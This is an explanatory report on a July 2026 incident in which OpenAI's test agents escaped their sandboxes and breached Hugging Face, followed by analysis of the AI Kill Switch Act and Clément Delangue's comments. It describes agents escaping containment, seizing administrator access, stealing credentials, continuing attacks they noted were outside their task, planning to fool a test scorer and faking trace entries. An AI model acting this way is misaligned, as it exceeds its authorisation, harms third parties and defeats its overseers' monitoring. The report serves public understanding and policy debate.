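# The Hugging Face CEO and the AI Kill Switch Act

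## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two members of Congress responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI model slowed or shut down. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not endorse the bill when CBS asked him on August 2, three weeks after the breach, whether he wanted the US government to have a kill switch for AI.

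### The company and the terms

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies publish AI models, the datasets used to train and test them, and small applications that use them. Customers can also keep private material there. Delangue co-founded the company, and OpenAI is a customer.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, change and run them. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are available only through the developer's service or a partner's, so the developer keeps the weights and can refuse a request or close an account.

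An AI agent is a model set up to act by itself over many steps. It runs a command, reads the output and picks the next command. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, each with its own task. Press accounts of this case often use "the model", "the agent" and "the agents" interchangeably, so the distinction matters when reading the numbers.

### A test with impossible questions

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can hack. One of its tests, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks for a working attack. The agent proves that the attack worked by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data from inside the target. To find the upper limit of its models' ability, OpenAI ran the test without the usual guardrails that make a model or its provider refuse certain requests. It relied on sandboxes for safety instead. Each agent worked in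 its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. But all the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and Artifactory could reach the internet.

Some of the tasks seem to have had no answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to the technical report it published on August 26. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

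The trouble began in May, before the test. During training runs, agents stuck on tasks with missing files discovered that they could leave notes in Artifactory for other agents to read. One note, on May 12, read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By May 26, agents had induced Artifactory to fetch material from the internet for them, and a team inside OpenAI noticed some of this at about that time. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, the company began training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model on June 11 that still had access to Artifactory. OpenAI later reviewed that model's training records and found that it had sometimes earned rewards for getting around its environment, and that such probing grew more common as training went on.

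On June 26 agents made themselves administrators of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The first episode ended more or less by accident. The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory on July 4, and the engineers who came to repair it found signs of the takeover. They shut the system down and rebuilt it, which wiped the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

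Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as OpenAI missing several warnings and failing to act on them. OpenAI uses milder language but concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board meant.

### From July 8 to July 13

The agents took about a day to get out again. On July 8 they reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory, and one of them started a new message board. On July 9 agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running online, and made it their base. On July 10 one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the others.

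The intrusion itself began early on Saturday, July 11, when an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose some of the company's passwords and keys. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's production machines. In under 13 hours, they went from having access to one machine to having administrator-level control across several groups of machines.

In late July METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 1,200 of them used the message board between July 8 and July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents later took part in the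 attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined the attack quickly, though some may not have stayed long.

Many of them noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that acknowledged this and carried on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another chose not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines, citing "huge ethical risks", but kept using the stolen access. Only a few considered alerting a human.

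In July, both companies thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answer key. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, disagreed. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had also read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag and fail those that had cheated. So they attacked Hugging Face hoping to find other runs of the test, from which they could learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. This is the better explanation, since agents that already had the answers had no reason to spend days stealing them. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how agents obtained their flags, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the attack did not improve their scores.

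The most quoted figure, 17,000 actions over four and a half days, comes from Hugging Face. The company published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, and Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had recovered logs from the agents' base on Modal and reconstructed about 17,600 actions from them, the first at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 on July 13. That span covers the whole campaign, including two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on July 9, mostly escape and preparation, and 7,677 on July 11. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* puts the time inside Hugging Face at about two and a half days,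 which is consistent with OpenAI's record of the first leaked secrets at 04:38 on July 11.

The figure of 17,600 overstates the number of actions against Hugging Face, but it is also less than the agents' total activity because it includes only what the company could recover. It does not conflict with the figures of 1,200 and 700, which are counts of agents. Hugging Face refers to "the agent" in its summary, understandably, since it saw a single campaign coming from a single base. Only OpenAI's records could show how many agents were behind it.

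### What the agents reached

The damage to Hugging Face's customers was small. The company found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. The agents had also opened some operational records of search queries. The company found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or applications.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging service. They copied a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file and re-uploaded pieces of other private data to public pages on Hugging Face, in one case after encrypting them. They also submitted a draft change to a private code repository, but nobody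 merged it, and it never reached the running service. The agents had enough access to do much more harm, and the main reason they didn't is that they were interested in a test scorer.

During the attack, the agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. They used two of the accounts to relay traffic or store data.

### Who noticed, and who stopped it

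Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a pattern in the security alarms it sorts with a language model. The agents were hard to remove because they rebuilt their access when one route closed. Hugging Face cut them off from its infrastructure on July 13, and the agent records that Wijk and colleagues examined support this. The company then fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

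Around the start of July 12, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of every central coordinator the investigators could identify. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply. The investigators do not know why the runs ended, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI was trying to stop the attack, since nobody there knew about it yet.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from end to end, and said that the company had called in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. The company had used an open model to analyse the attack, but could not tell whose model the attacking system used. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company had still not named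 a culprit.

OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's agents were still active, now inside its own research network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. A monitoring tool detected unusual activity there at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. They found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left behind, and on July 20 they contacted the company so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken the same ones, which is how the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

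OpenAI's own shutdown came in stages. By the end of July 20 it had blocked any new launch of ExploitGym and removed Artifactory from the test environment. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly involved, but it found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. On July 25 it halted all training and use of the main model. OpenAI now has software that monitors agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI estimates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

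### Which models did it

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) blamed a combination of its models, "including GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model". Early press coverage focused on GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model named. "Pre-release" also suggested that the other model would soon go on sale. OpenAI corrected that impression on July 28, saying the unnamed model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release.

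The August report attributes most of the attack to the prototype, including the main chain of break-ins at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents. The public never had access to it, and OpenAI says that only a few of its staff used it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a lesser part. One repeated a break-in that the prototype's agents had carried out first, another copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one, and several used the message board. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents ran with fewer safeguards than the version sold to customers. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its production set-up and instructions cut a model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the level measured under test conditions.

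### How far the independent report goes

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 agent traces, which are records of what engineers asked an agent to do and each step it then took. These traces also included the agent's written reasoning. The investigators accepted no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because the traces were far too long for three people to read. AI agents did much of the reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators describe them as often unreliable. The investigators could not put questions to the prototype.

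The traces themselves are not fully reliable, because agents had developed a way to make a trace show one command while they ran another. At least 96 of the traces contain such fakes. Those the investigators found were small trials meant for the automated scorer, not for human readers. The investigators could have missed subtler ones.

OpenAI also chose the study period, June 26 to July 13, and had the right to remove non-public information from the text. The investigators state that, apart from the removals they mark, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting in outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by the findings.

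The independent firms provide the best available evidence of what the agents did and why. They offer very little on OpenAI's conduct, because their agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident and how the behaviour arose in training. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also omits the prompt it gave the agents. Hugging Face was a party to the exchanges of July 17 and July 20, but the public has only OpenAI's account of the rest of what happened inside OpenAI, including the decision in June to let the test continue.

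## What the AI Kill Switch Act says

Two members of the House of Representatives, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Congressional Record (2026) for that day lists it as H.R. 9917, referred to the Committee on Homeland Security. The bill would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would then require large AI companies to keep a working off switch for their models, and could order them to use it.

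Lieu's website carries a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Most of the bill's text, and probably all of it, therefore existed before the public knew about the incident that its sponsors cite. The quotations below come from the draft. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), which links to the introduced version, gives the same coverage tests, deadlines for rules and incident reports, and daily penalties. Finer points, such as the timetable for appeals, could differ between the two versions.

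### Which companies the bill covers

Coverage depends on two definitions, one for the AI system and one for the company. "Covered technology" is an AI system whose development took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the going US price of cloud computing, as determined by DHS. Because the test uses cloud prices rather than actual spending, a company that trained a model on its own chips could not avoid coverage by showing that it spent less. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power before reaching the threshold. The draft's word is "developed", which could include experiments before the final training run, though Broadband Breakfast describes the $100 million as the cost of training.

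A "covered entity" must meet all of these conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to third parties through a hosted service, a programmatic interface (a channel through which a customer's software sends requests to the model) or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

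The bill covers only companies that have both an expensive model and high revenue from AI, so a company that earns billions from AI that cost little to build is exempt. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that first passed $500 million in 2027 would come under the bill in 2028.

The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes the duties as falling on developers. The draft's definition is based on operating a model, so a company that sold access to another firm's model could also be a covered entity if it earned enough from it. The draft is less clear on whether revenue from several models counts together. "Such technology" could mean one model or all of a company's covered models, and the reading could determine whether a company with four models earning $200 million each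 is covered.

The draft exempts anyone who operates or offers a covered technology "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". This exempts almost nobody under the current thresholds, since an organisation that offers only non-commercial use is unlikely to earn $500 million from it. The exemption could matter later, because the thresholds are only starting values. DHS would have to revise the definitions of covered entity and covered technology by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency that would administer the bill.

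In each revision, CISA would have to weigh the burden on small businesses against the need to cover companies whose work could advance national-security capabilities, including in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would also have to consider what the models can do, how companies deploy them and how they make the weights available. That last factor is the only part of the draft that would let CISA treat open models differently. The draft doesn't limit how far CISA could raise or lower either figure, but the agency could not use a revision to cover anyone who qualifies for the exemption.

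The draft bill defines a covered security incident in the statute itself, so only Congress could change the definition. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also determine which incidents the bill covers, but the draft does not give CISA that power.

### The shutdown capability and the incident report

DHS would have the same 90 days to issue a rule requiring every covered entity to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

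- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS has identified as a risk;
- shut the technology down.

Suspending a single account is the narrowest of these and probably the one companies would use most. The risk can be a covered incident or a breach of the law or the company's own terms of service. The draft does not explain how shutting a model down differs from stopping its inference. It also does not specify how quickly the switch must work or require companies to test it. DHS could settle these points in its rule.

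While writing the rule, DHS would also have to consider what the draft calls a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". This is a range of steps, from mild to severe, for responding to evidence that a model already in use poses a credible risk of a covered incident. The mildest is throttling, which means slowing the model's output, limiting users' access to it or reducing its computing power. A company might also disable one capability, suspend the model, shut it down, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. DHS would have to take into account the risk that any of these steps could itself disrupt critical infrastructure. DHS would only have to consider the framework, and could leave it out of the rule.

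Within 180 days of enactment, CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down covered technology. If the agency took the full 180 days, companies would have to comply with the binding rule for three months before they saw the standards.

The duty to have an off switch would begin with the rule. DHS's power to order a shutdown rests instead on definitions already in the statute, so DHS could apparently issue an order on the day the bill became law, even though the company would not yet be required to have an off switch.

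The rule would also require a company to report a covered incident to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it, more than three times the length of the July campaign. The draft does not specify what the report must contain, and it protects any non-public information in the report from disclosure. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) instead says in its summary that a company must report within 15 days if it uses one of its shutdown capabilities. Under the draft's wording, a company would not have to report suspending a fraudster's account, but it would have to report finding that its model had been hiding something from a monitoring system, even if it left the model running.

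### What counts as a covered incident

DHS could issue an order only after a covered incident, of which there are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology;
- conduct by the technology that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
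- a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing that uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions. An exclusion like this is necessary because testers deliberately try to provoke concealment and disobedience, and without it a company would have to report to DHS every time they succeeded. But the draft doesn't separately define "structured testing", and the exclusion is much harder to apply when a test escapes its environment, as OpenAI's did in July.

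Only one of the four kinds of covered incident requires any harm. A model that hid a single action from monitoring software and damaged nothing would have caused a covered incident. The draft does not require catastrophic harm, although the sponsors' release refers to ordering the shutdown of a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* also reports that DHS could act when a deployed model causes such harm, but it lists the four kinds of incident correctly. The draft limits concealment to concealment "by such technology" but does not limit sabotage of a shutdown instruction in this way, so an employee who blocked a shutdown could also cause a covered incident.

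The loss-of-control scenario is the broadest of the four. The draft defines it as a covered technology pursuing, outside structured testing, "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". It gives four examples: disobeying the developer or operator in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The word "including" introduces the list, so other unintended goals would also count. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, paraphrases the definition as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend, but the draft asks whether the goal was intended and does not require the action to be risky.

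Goals and actions are hard to separate. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent removes a safety restriction to do so. This is an unauthorised change to a safety restriction, one of the draft's illustrations. The company could argue that it never lost control because the agent was still pursuing the goal it was given, a working program. DHS could reply that getting around the restriction became a goal in itself, and that Congress included the illustration to cover this case. DHS would have the stronger argument, since all four illustrations describe behaviour and would add little if only an agent's final aim mattered. But this reading makes the category very large, because even a trivial change to a setting could qualify.

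The draft also leaves unclear whether a person's misuse of a model counts as a loss of control, because it mentions "operators" and "users" separately and defines neither. If a criminal tells a model to break into a bank, the model is pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor the company running it intended. Under a literal reading, that is a loss of control unless the criminal counts as an operator, even though the model did what its user asked.

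In their release, the sponsors also claim that the bill addresses any future incident in which a deployed model has "insufficient guardrails", and they cite the Commerce Department's use of export controls against two Anthropic models in June. Roll Call reports that, according to Anthropic, the department acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. Under the draft, finding such a weakness is not a covered incident, so DHS would have no grounds for an order unless someone exploited the weakness in a way that met one of the four definitions.

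### How DHS would issue a shutdown order

The power belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto it.

The secretary must then determine that a covered incident "has occurred". A credible risk of one would be enough to trigger the graduated framework, but not to justify an order. The draft sets no standard of proof for the determination, and the company has no right to a hearing beforehand.

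Once the secretary has made that finding, DHS "may" order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The company would then have to do the following as soon as practicable:

- preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatically collected records of how the system ran;
- tell operators and users, as far as it can, about the order and how it might affect them;
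- confirm to DHS that it has carried out the order.

A company that shuts down a model under the bill therefore keeps it and could restart it later, and investigators would have something to examine. However, the duty to preserve records begins only with the shutdown order, so the draft does not require the company to preserve them between an incident and the order.

When the company confirms that it has complied, DHS must check, and can do so by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or another kind of forensic review. It must also report to Congress on the incident, naming the company and setting out the finding behind the order and each action the order required. The act sets no deadline for that report, no expiry date for the order and no procedure for lifting the order when the danger has passed.

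### Whether DHS could order a slowdown

According to most accounts of the bill, including the sponsors' release and Broadband Breakfast's coverage, DHS could order a slowdown, among other measures. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the secretary could decide to "slow or suppress" a model. In an opinion article, Lieu describes a slowdown as the first option and a stronger measure as the last resort. According to Tom's Hardware, the emergency power covers every step from throttling to full shutdown.

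The draft mentions throttling only among the measures that DHS must consider when it writes its rule. Under the order clause, an order "may include" any of the listed capabilities that every company must have: stopping inference, ending access, suspending access or shutting the technology down.

The sponsors' reading is probably still right. "May include" suggests that the list is not complete, and it would be odd to require proportionate orders while ruling out the gentlest kind. But a company ordered to throttle its model could argue in court that Congress had listed the actions it had in mind and left this one out. The company might also be unable to comply, because throttling is missing from the list of mandatory capabilities too, and nobody would have to build the controls for it unless DHS wrote it into the rule. It is also unclear whether DHS or the company, on its own judgement, would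 start the graduated steps before an incident, when there is only a credible risk.

### Appeals

A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider it. The secretary then has five days to decide, and no answer in that time counts as a refusal. The order stays in force throughout.

The company can also ask the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order, but it must file within 60 days of the order, not of the secretary's refusal. The draft doesn't require a company to petition DHS first. It bars a pause during a petition to the secretary but has no similar rule for the court, so the judges could presumably suspend an order while they heard the case.

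### Penalties

Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. For any other violation, such as failing to keep the shutdown capability or to report an incident, the maximum is $2 million a day. The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the top figure as $20 million "per violation", but the draft applies it to each day of a violation.

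Suppose a company receives a shutdown order at noon on a Monday and believes DHS has made a mistake. It keeps its model running and files its petition at the deadline, noon on Wednesday. DHS does not reply, so the petition fails five days later, at noon the following Monday. The company has now defied the order for seven days and, at up to $20 million a day, risks a penalty of up to $140 million. If it had petitioned within the first hour, the petition would have failed after about five days, with roughly $100 million at stake.

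The penalty could well be lower. DHS must first give the company reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In setting the amount, it must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how much the company was to blame, and whether the company had broken the rules before, tried in good faith to comply and disclosed the violation voluntarily. The company might also dispute the first day or so of the violation, since the draft requires it to act "as soon as practicable" and sets no fixed deadline. A separate provision excuses trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, which might cover a late incident report.

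The maximum penalty is largest, relative to revenue, for the smallest covered companies. One that earns $500 million a year from its covered technology takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a $20 million daily penalty is about 15 times its daily revenue, and a $140 million penalty is 28% of its annual revenue. A company that earns more than about $7.3 billion a year from the technology takes in more each day than the maximum daily penalty, before counting its costs.

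Besides imposing fines, DHS could subpoena witnesses and documents, take testimony under oath, and investigate inside the United States and, where the law allows, abroad. It could also refer a violation, or one that seemed imminent, to the Attorney General, who could then sue in federal district court for "appropriate relief", which could include an injunction. For a company with enough revenue to absorb fines of $20 million a day, an injunction would be the more serious threat, because a judge can hold the company in contempt for disobeying it.

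## What Hugging Face's CEO said about the bill

Ten days after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Delangue appeared on *Face the Nation*, Margaret Brennan's Sunday political programme on CBS. Most of the interview was about the breach. Brennan asked one question about the bill, near the end, but Delangue answered a different question. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he explains fairly fully what he thinks should follow the attack but never quite says what he thinks of the kill switch.

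### The position he set out

Brennan began by asking whether the attack was a crime, and Delangue did not directly say that it was. He said people associate cyberattacks with governments and hacker groups, not a prominent American company, and that Hugging Face had gone to the authorities because it was obliged to. But he insisted that such attacks "need to stay illegal" and that companies must be accountable for the agents they create. He warned that otherwise everyone would face attacks all the time, and he asked policymakers to think about how the law should treat this new kind of risk.

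In another interview, quoted in CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Clement Delangue*, he said more bluntly that it is a crime for one American company to run cyberattacks against another. He added that much of the harm people could do in society would be easy, and that most of it doesn't happen because people consider it wrong. This helps explain why he starts with the law rather than technical controls. Courts can deter the company running an agent, though not the agent itself, and a company that expects to pay for a break-in will spend more on preventing one.

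When Brennan suggested that OpenAI's developers had lost control, Delangue blamed the breach on engineers' mistakes. He compared an agent to a dishwasher, which heats the water, washes and dries without its owner checking every step, but causes problems if it leaks or someone puts the wrong product in it. The comparison fits his argument about accountability, because when a dishwasher floods a kitchen, people ask who built it and who loaded it. Calling an AI "rogue" makes it easier for its developer to be seen as another victim.

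The dishwasher comparison is less convincing as a description of the breach. A faulty dishwasher leaks, whereas the July agents looked for a way out, and many kept going after noting that the attack was outside their assignment. Delangue could not have known all of this, because the investigators had not yet published what they found in the agents' reasoning. He also sounded less sure by the end of the interview, when he said the agents' records would help show whether the mistake was a human's, the system's or the AI's. People did make mistakes, such as leaving the package store connected to the internet, but these better explain how the agents could attack Hugging Face than why so many did.

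Brennan then raised the Trump administration's policy on new models. As she described it, the government can take 30 days to judge how dangerous a model is before its release. The attack had happened during development, so she asked whether any existing regulation would prevent another. Delangue took the attack as a clear example of why "preventing releases" of AI models doesn't work. He has a point, since a check at release comes too late to prevent harm done in testing, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage. But the breach shows only that such a check is not enough, and it is very little evidence of how many attacks by released models a check might prevent.

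In the CEO's view, an open model had worked when Hugging Face responded to the attack. The guardrails on closed models blocked the work, so the company ran an open model on its own machines. When Brennan objected that the model was Chinese, he replied that Hugging Face had used an American version, modified by Nvidia, and that anyone can adapt an open model this way wherever it comes from. More broadly, he argued that the danger arises when powerful systems attack weak ones, so wider access makes the world safer by letting defenders keep pace.

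He also wanted companies to be required to disclose cyberattacks by agents so that everyone could learn from them. He said that outsiders should be able to see the agent traces, and that regulation and companies' own practices could then build on what the traces showed.

These proposals fit together quite well. Liability would give developers a reason to be careful, disclosure would show everyone else what had gone wrong, and open models would give potential victims the means to respond. Unlike a kill switch, these measures do not depend on an official recognising a dangerous model in time and making the right decision within hours. This is probably the best argument against the bill that someone could build from Delangue's remarks, though he did not make it himself.

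### His answer about the kill switch

Brennan described the bill as letting Homeland Security order AI firms to shut down or slow down their models "if they're too dangerous", and asked Delangue whether he wanted it. Delangue did not answer yes or no, but said that concentrating capabilities behind closed doors, or even keeping models from the public, "isn't really a solution", because the July attack came from unreleased models. He said the answer was to give more people access and make the technology more transparent, which was "actually the opposite" of limiting progress or preventing releases. He then moved on to mandatory disclosure.

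Almost all of this concerns who may have a model, while the bill concerns orders to a particular company after a covered incident. A limit on releases applies in advance and keeps a model from people who have done nothing wrong with it. Nothing in the draft requires developers to keep a model closed or get permission to release it. Someone could consistently want every model to be open and want the government to be able to stop OpenAI's servers in an emergency. Someone else could want strict limits on releases but not trust the Department of Homeland Security with an off switch.

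Brennan's wording may have contributed to the confusion. She left out the requirement that a covered incident must already have happened, and a power to act against models that are "too dangerous" sounds like the pre-release review they had just been discussing. "Slow down" is also ambiguous. In the bill, it means throttling a model that is already running, but people in the AI industry have argued for years about whether to slow down AI development. Delangue's reference to "limiting the progress" would be a natural reply to a proposal to slow development.

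Delangue's remarks on CBS suggest three objections to an emergency order, though he made none of them himself. If the trouble came from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use, a law aimed at companies that offer models to third parties might miss the next case as well. An order that ended access to a model would also take it away from any defenders who relied on it. And a shutdown power could concentrate power in the government, just as closed models concentrate it in a few companies. CEOInterviews.AI reports that Delangue has elsewhere warned that excessive government intervention could have that effect, but on CBS he was complaining about the "closed doors" of AI companies.

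Brennan did not press him. She asked whether disclosure was the kind of regulation he wanted, he answered "More transparency", and the interview ended shortly afterwards. He may have said more in CBS News' *Full Interview* (2026), a longer recording of which the programme broadcast only a portion. The network's page for the recording dates the broadcast to July 19. This must be an error, because the page also names OpenAI as the source of the attack, and OpenAI did not admit responsibility until July 21.

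### How the press read him

Two days later, The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* described his position in three ways before the body of the article. In the headline, Delangue "warns against" a kill switch. The line beneath it describes him as "ambivalent" about the bill, and the picture caption says he "stopped short of supporting" it.

The caption is accurate, and it includes his call for mandatory disclosure of attacks, which was how he answered Brennan. The headline goes too far in describing a warning, because Delangue never mentioned a shutdown, a slowdown order or Homeland Security. Anyone who read only the headline would think he opposed the bill. "Ambivalent" is closer, but it suggests that he had weighed the bill and found things to like and dislike in it, when he named no merits or faults.

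His answer is still some evidence of what he thinks. A supporter of the bill would probably have said yes, since the question invited it and the bill's sponsors were citing the attack on his company. His statement that the solution is "the opposite" of restriction suggests that he is sceptical. But he may have avoided the question on television for other reasons, such as not having read the ten-day-old bill. Overall, he declined to endorse the bill and preferred other measures.

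CBS News did not treat the exchange as news. *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* takes its headline from his description of the attack as "very weird and unprecedented".

### What he has said since

A month later, on September 3, Delangue and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went on CNBC to announce that Nvidia was buying Hugging Face. The presenter, Becky Quick, mentioned security experts' worries that the reasoning of a new OpenAI model would be harder to monitor, and asked Delangue, "Can you stop some of these agents?" He replied that "locking everything behind closed doors doesn't work" and that the real risk is a massive imbalance of power (CNBC, *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue*, 2026). He said that if attacks became more sophisticated, defences would too.

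This question was plainly about stopping agents and did not involve the bill, yet Delangue again answered by talking about access. So the misunderstanding over Brennan's wording cannot be the whole explanation. Delangue seems to see AI safety mainly as a contest between attackers and defenders, in which the aim is to keep the sides even. If so, switching off one attacker is of limited use because there will be others. This view is reasonable for criminals who can choose among many models. It fits the July attack less well, because all the agents were running on one company's computers and that company could have stopped them.

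In August, Delangue had asked policymakers to consider the legal framework for a new kind of risk, without saying what they should conclude. By mid-September he had apparently become more sceptical of new rules. Bolt (2026), in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*, reported on September 17 that he thought existing cyber laws were probably sufficient to govern AI. Bolt's headline describes him as rejecting a "new regulatory empire", which is a much more combative position.

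The change is smaller than it looks, because when he said in August that attacks should "stay" illegal, he was already assuming that the law prohibited them. He also still supports some new obligations. Later in September he addressed the UN Security Council by video, at a meeting on AI and international security that France had convened and to which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also invited. According to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), he called for binding rules on publishing the logs and full traces of agents that escape from their test environments. Existing cyber laws hardly seem sufficient if companies also need this new duty, unless he meant that those laws are enough to punish attacks and that only disclosure rules are missing. CEOInterviews.AI also lists him as an advocate of liability laws for autonomous agents, which complicates his position further.

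At the UN he also broadened his main argument. On CBS he had been concerned about the imbalance between attackers and defenders, and he now extended that concern to the gap between a few companies and everyone else, and between a few countries and the rest of the world. The biggest risk, he told the Council, "is not powerful AI. It's asymmetry of powerful AI." He was, if anything, more moderate about closed development than before, saying that keeping some systems behind closed doors "is not enough", where in August and on CNBC he had said that it did not work. Goodtech, which is openly enthusiastic about open-source software, presents the speech as an attack on a handful of opaque private conglomerates, but the English quotations are milder.

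Overall, he became somewhat more opposed to new regulation, but the evidence doesn't show that he turned against the kill switch. The nearest he has come to opposing the bill is his claim that existing laws are sufficient, which would make it unnecessary. He does not appear to have given a direct answer about the bill since August 2. CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) shows that when he returned to *Face the Nation* on December 6, Brennan opened with a warning that Anthropic and OpenAI had just issued. The remarks that drew coverage afterwards were about Nvidia.

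### His interest in open models

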